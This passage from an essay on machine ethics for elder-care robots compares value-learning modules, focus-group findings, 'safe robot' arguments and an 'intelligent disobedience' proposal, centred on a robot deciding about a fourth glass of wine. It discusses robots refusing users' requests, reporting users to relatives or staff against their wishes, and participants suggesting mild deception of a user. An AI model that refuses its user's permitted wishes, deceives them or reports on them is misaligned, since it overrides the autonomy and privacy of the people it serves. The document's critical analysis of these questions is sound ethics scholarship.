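In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) objects to letting ethicists decide such cases for other people. She argues that reasonable people disagree about how to live, and that liberal democracies let them choose for themselves. It is also unclear what would make someone an expert on whether another adult should have a drink. The Andersons' principle has a further drawback here, because it weighs autonomy against harm in the same way for every patient.

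Misselhorn proposes a hybrid design. Its top-down part is a list of values based on the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need in order to live well, such as bodily health and the freedom to form their own idea of a good life. The bottom-up part learns how much each value matters to the particular user. Building it would take four steps:

1. Researchers interview older people about which values matter to them in care, and discuss the answers in focus groups with ethicists.
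2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict. For example, should the robot intervene when someone hasn't moved for a while, and should it send medical data to a hospital?
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into algorithms that can recognise the values at stake and weigh them.
4. In the user's home, the robot presents the scenarios, and the user chooses between the options. From the choices it builds a profile of the user's values, which it keeps adjusting as the user comments on its decisions.

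Misselhorn gives no formula for the weighing, but we can illustrate how it might work with invented numbers. Suppose the woman's choices imply a weight of 5 for autonomy and 3 for health. Bringing the wine respects her autonomy by one degree and harms her health by one, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2, and the robot brings it. If she has just taken a sleeping tablet, the harm might rise to three degrees. The score then falls to 5 − 9 = −4, and the robot objects. If a neighbour gave autonomy a weight of 3 and health a weight of 6, the robot would object to a fourth glass even without the tablet, because the score would be 3 − 6 = −3.

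The profile determines how much her health counts, but the robot can't learn about the sleeping tablet from it. Most of the difficulty of noticing lies in the third step, where Misselhorn says what the algorithms must achieve but not how. When Misselhorn published this roadmap, nobody had built the system. Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who live at home, are physically frail and can still make the basic decisions about their lives. It would not suit a self-driving car, whose decisions affect many people besides its owner.

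Misselhorn also argues that purely bottom-up designs belong in the laboratory rather than in care robots, because it is hard to predict what such systems will do, explain their decisions or tell when they have learned enough.

### The moral avatar

*Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) develops the module into a "moral avatar", a care robot that represents or extends its user's moral character. Such a robot might respect a user's wishes better than relatives who are tempted to impose their own views. The user must be able to override it at any time, so it could object to the wine but could not ultimately refuse it.

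Some readers will worry that handing moral decisions to a machine gives up part of autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to choose moral principles and act on them oneself. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when its users can't decide for themselves, and that working through the scenarios exercises their moral judgement. A remote-controlled robot would leave even more decisions to them, but it couldn't remind them to take a medicine they were about to forget.

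The first reply has the awkward consequence that an avatar has no decision to make about the wine, because the woman can decide whether to have another glass and has just done so. At most, the avatar might remind her about the sleeping tablet before bringing the glass. It would be more useful if she were unconscious on the floor and the robot had to choose whom to call.

A more basic objection is that care always involves dependence and vulnerability, so autonomy is the wrong value to put at its centre. Misselhorn thinks this view risks patronising people who want to run their own lives. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, try to avoid choosing between autonomy and vulnerability by using both as guiding principles. They warn that a robot programmed only to promote a patient's good might refuse requests or report private intentions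 to staff. The two principles together describe the woman's position well, but they don't settle which should take priority in the case of the wine.

Misselhorn concedes that robots could leave older people isolated, because carers are sometimes their only visitors, and suggests that richer countries could also admit more migrant care workers.

Continuous learning creates another problem. If the woman became depressed and overrode the robot every evening, it would conclude that health mattered less to her and stop objecting, just when an objection might help most. In the 2019 article, Misselhorn discusses the related danger that some old people feel useless and come to believe they deserve little. She proposes discussing such beliefs in the interviews and focus groups. That might improve the list of values, but it would not help a user whose outlook worsens after the robot arrives. If a user's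 choices changed suddenly, the robot could ask her about the change before updating her profile.

### What older people said

The European project ACCOMPANY (Acceptable Robotic Companions for Ageing Years) consulted older people about its robot, the Care-O-bot 3. The robot was meant to help people who needed some support to stay in their own homes but had no significant cognitive impairment. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, describes 21 focus groups with 123 people, including carers. It reports the views of the 55 older participants, who met in nine groups: 19 people in France, 10 in the Netherlands and 26 in the UK. Each group discussed four invented householders.

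| Householder | Conflict | What participants tended to think |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marie | She doesn't want to walk about, although it would help her recover | They sympathised, but some said that accepting the robot meant agreeing to work with it |
| Frank | He resists going online, where he might make friends | The robot could encourage him to try a fishing forum, as long as he could refuse |
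| Nina | She is rude to the robot, as she is to people | The Dutch groups mostly favoured politeness, while others found it infantilising for a robot to correct her |
| Louis | He doesn't want the robot to report his falls, and he gambles online | He could try to get up by himself, but the robot should call for help if he couldn't. Views on the gambling varied |

Participants gave great weight to the householders' wishes, usually assuming the householders were of sound mind. They also looked for compromises. One Dutch participant suggested the robot could postpone a walk for an hour and a half so Marie could finish watching television. Some tolerated a surprising amount of manipulation. A French participant proposed showing Frank the fishing forum and pretending to have pressed the wrong button.

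Louis's gambling is the closest match to the wine. Many participants said his money was his to enjoy, while others would have limited his access to the site in case he couldn't pay his bills. Participants agreed that the robot should provide some kind of safety net for falls, but not on how serious a situation had to be before the robot overrode him.

The results are useful because the participants were close in age to the robot's intended users, but Draper and colleagues don't report how many held each view. The participants were also judging imaginary householders, and a person who accepts in a discussion that a robot should report Louis's falls might feel differently when it reports their own.

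ACCOMPANY's framework for the Care-O-bot contains six values:

- autonomy, or choosing one's own goals and how to pursue them;
- independence, or carrying out those choices without needing other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, or having the means to do so;
- safety;
- privacy;
- social connectedness.

The framework puts autonomy first because it starts from the norms for younger adults, who may take risks and make mistakes. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, they should be able to turn off the robot's reminders about it. Safety takes priority only when the possible harm is serious. The robot should refuse to drop its user from a balcony, and may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. Heavy drinking falls between refusing a walking frame and being dropped from a balcony, but the framework doesn't say exactly where.

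This order is nearly the reverse of Poulsen's rule about wellbeing. It also differs from the preferences of several vision-language models in RobotValues, which gave privacy a low priority.

### The case for safe robots without moral judgement

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that a care robot needs any of this. People already live with dangerous machines. They make them safer by adding protective features, such as guards on lawnmowers, or by limiting where they use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so people train it to be safe and reliable, but they don't expect it to reason about ethics.

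The argument works fairly well for the living-room example. A locked dispenser would keep the woman's tablets off the carpet and record which ones she had taken out. A grille over the vacuum cleaner's inlet would keep out any she dropped. A robot that couldn't carry bottles or glasses would never have to decide about the wine. All three measures are easier to test than moral sensitivity, and if one failed, it would be fairly clear who was responsible.

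Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think a robot that judges its user's requests could do harm by restricting people's freedom. They imagine a woman trying to drive away from a violent partner after a few drinks. Her car detects the alcohol and won't start. A rule against drunk driving is a good one, but the car can't detect that she is in danger. They doubt that anyone knows enough about moral truth to program it into a machine, and worry that people who relied on such machines would become worse at moral reasoning.

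They dislike the word "moral" here too, because it invites users to believe that the robot cares about them. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (August 2026) makes a related point about cars, arguing that a machine could behave just as a virtuous person does and still not be a moral agent, because it doesn't act for the right reasons. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call the machines "safe robots", and want a moratorium on selling any that supposedly reason about ethics.

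In other work, which Pirni and colleagues discuss, van Wynsberghe recommends building the values of good care into care robots from the start. The disagreement is about whether the robot should also make moral decisions once it is in use.

### What the machine ethicists replied

Fabio Fossa, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, shows that a safe robot can still wrong someone. He imagines a very ill patient with sound judgement who decides to stop eating. The robot that feeds her carries on, gently and without injuring her. It meets every safety standard but ignores the most important decision she has left. Fossa argues more generally that if a task requires moral judgement from a person, automating the whole task gives the machine a moral role, whether or not its designers plan for one.

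The Andersons add that ethics includes doing good as well as avoiding harm, and that many people who want to stay at home can't find a trained carer. But they also think machines shouldn't decide where ethicists disagree, and reasonable people disagree about at least some versions of the wine case. This makes their position closer to their critics' than the tone of the exchange suggests.

Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher in Colombia, accepts that designers can write suitable rules for a machine with a narrow task, such as a cash dispenser or the care robots of 2019. He expects robots to need moral reasoning once they can learn facts in any domain and move around freely. Vision-language models have since brought robots much closer to learning facts in any domain.

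The roboticist Alan Winfield is the most sceptical of the contributors. He values artificial moral agents as scientific experiments but doubts that using them in the real world is wise. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than a line of code. He also considers the proposed moratorium premature, since in 2019 only a few laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun commercial development.

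Much of the dispute depends on how narrow a robot's task can be. For a vacuum cleaner, van Wynsberghe and Robbins seem right, because a grille would protect the tablets. A companion robot is harder to restrict because people want it for many uses. Restricting it also involves a moral judgement. A manufacturer that makes a robot that can't carry wine has decided about the fourth glass for every customer, including the dying patient and the woman with a birthday. The advantage is that a person made the decision and can answer for it.

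Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own best example supports a third possibility, that a machine can help with noticing and leave the judging to somebody else. Corti is an AI system that checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing, then informs the human operator, who decides what to do. They approve of Corti because it has no moral role, but it does detect something that matters a great deal. Its task is easier than a companion robot's, though, because the callers have already asked for help.

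### Intelligent disobedience

Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, propose a robot that can recognise a problem with a request, look for an alternative and refuse if necessary. The idea comes from guide dogs, whose trainers teach them to disobey unsafe commands. In the example, Mohammed lives in a care home where smoking is forbidden. He has breathing problems and depression, and he misses cigarettes. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot would follow five steps:

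1. It starts from fixed objectives, above all to protect his physical and mental health.
2. It works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. It works out how he plans to do that. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette.
4. It checks the plan against the fixed objectives and finds a conflict, because smoking could make his breathing worse.
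5. It tries to resolve the conflict. It might say that it can't fetch the bag, explain why, and suggest gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

The last step is the most attractive part of the proposal. Offering Mohammed a nurse leaves him free to say no, and Paster and colleagues recognise that a blunt refusal could worsen his depression. They would also have the robot adapt its explanation to the person, so it might just tell a visitor who asked for cigarettes that smoking isn't allowed.

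The third step is much weaker. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. He would probably insist on having his phone too, so the robot can learn very little from his insistence. They also admit that the robot assumes he shares its concern for his health, when he might prefer to smoke. They suggest testing the idea in simulations and in a video game where one person plays the resident and another the robot, but they report no results.

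The comparison with guide dogs also fails when the person already knows the risk. A blind person who steps towards an unseen car doesn't want to be hit, so the dog's disobedience serves the handler's own aim. Mohammed presumably knows cigarettes are bad for his lungs, and the woman knows she has had three glasses of wine. If they want to go ahead anyway, the robot has no hidden danger to protect them from. The comparison would fit better if the woman had forgotten that she took a sleeping tablet.

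Refusing may not prevent the harm, either. If the robot won't bring the wine, the woman can walk to the kitchen for it, and an 82-year-old who has drunk three glasses might be safer drinking a fourth in her chair than making that walk.

### What a false alarm costs

Asking, refusing and calling someone have very different costs when nothing is wrong. Suppose the fourth glass was harmless and the robot responded anyway.

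| Response | Cost to her privacy | Cost to her independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask her about it | Small if she is alone, but guests learn that the robot counts her drinks | She has to account for a drink in her own home |
| Refuse to bring it | Guests may guess the reason | She goes without, or takes the risk of fetching it |
| Tell her daughter | Her daughter learns how much she drinks and can't unlearn it | Her daughter may start to check on her, or press her to move into a care home |
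| Tell her doctor | The drinking may enter her medical record | The doctor may put later complaints down to alcohol |
| Let a remote operator look | A stranger sees the room and everyone in it | She may start to behave as if somebody were always watching |

A robot should therefore need more evidence before it phones someone than before it asks a question. Let p be the probability that there is a real problem, B the benefit of responding if there is one, and C the cost of responding if there isn't. Responding is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

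p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that either response would do 20 units of good if the problem were real. If an unnecessary question does 1 unit of harm, the robot should ask whenever the probability of a problem is above about 5 per cent. If an unnecessary call to her daughter does 20 units of harm, the robot should call only when the probability is above 50 per cent. If the woman guards her privacy closely and puts that harm at 80 units, the threshold for calling rises to 80 per cent.

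No sensor can measure C, so somebody has to choose it, and that should normally be the woman. Setting C may be a better use for Misselhorn's value profile than deciding about the wine, because the profile would then determine how readily the robot involves other people in her life.

Asking also helps because the answer can change the probability. If she says that the glass is for a friend, the robot can bring it. But frequent questions would be a burden, even if each one is minor. At the earlier calculation's rate of ten false alarms a day, she would have to explain herself seventy times a week. If the robot passed one in ten of those alarms to her daughter, the daughter would get a needless call every day.

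Calling someone also moves the judgement to a person who may know less than the robot. A daughter who hears only "four glasses of wine" doesn't know about the six-hour lunch. The robot should report what it observed and what it doesn't know, and leave out its theory about the cause. ACCOMPANY's framework includes a good example of a more cautious response. If sensors detect a flood, the robot or the house can cut off the water and then ask the householder what to do. This stops the immediate danger without telling an outsider, and the householder can reverse the decision.

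The woman could agree in advance on when the robot should call someone. Draper and colleagues think householders should understand and accept such terms before they get a robot. Winfield wants an older person to be able to ask a robot what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine, and get a plain answer. If the robot noticed something the agreement didn't cover, such as a bruise, it could speak to her first and contact someone else only if she couldn't answer or seemed to be in serious danger.

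Wine complicates even this arrangement, because it can gradually impair the judgement that the robot is supposed to respect. After three glasses, the woman may or may not be capable of choosing a fourth, and a robot that wrongly treats her as incapable will humiliate her. In the morning she could, for example, tell it to bring no more than three glasses on days when she takes a sleeping tablet, but in the evening she might tell it to forget what she said. Neely's appeal to prior consent favours the morning instruction, while Misselhorn's right to override favours the evening one.
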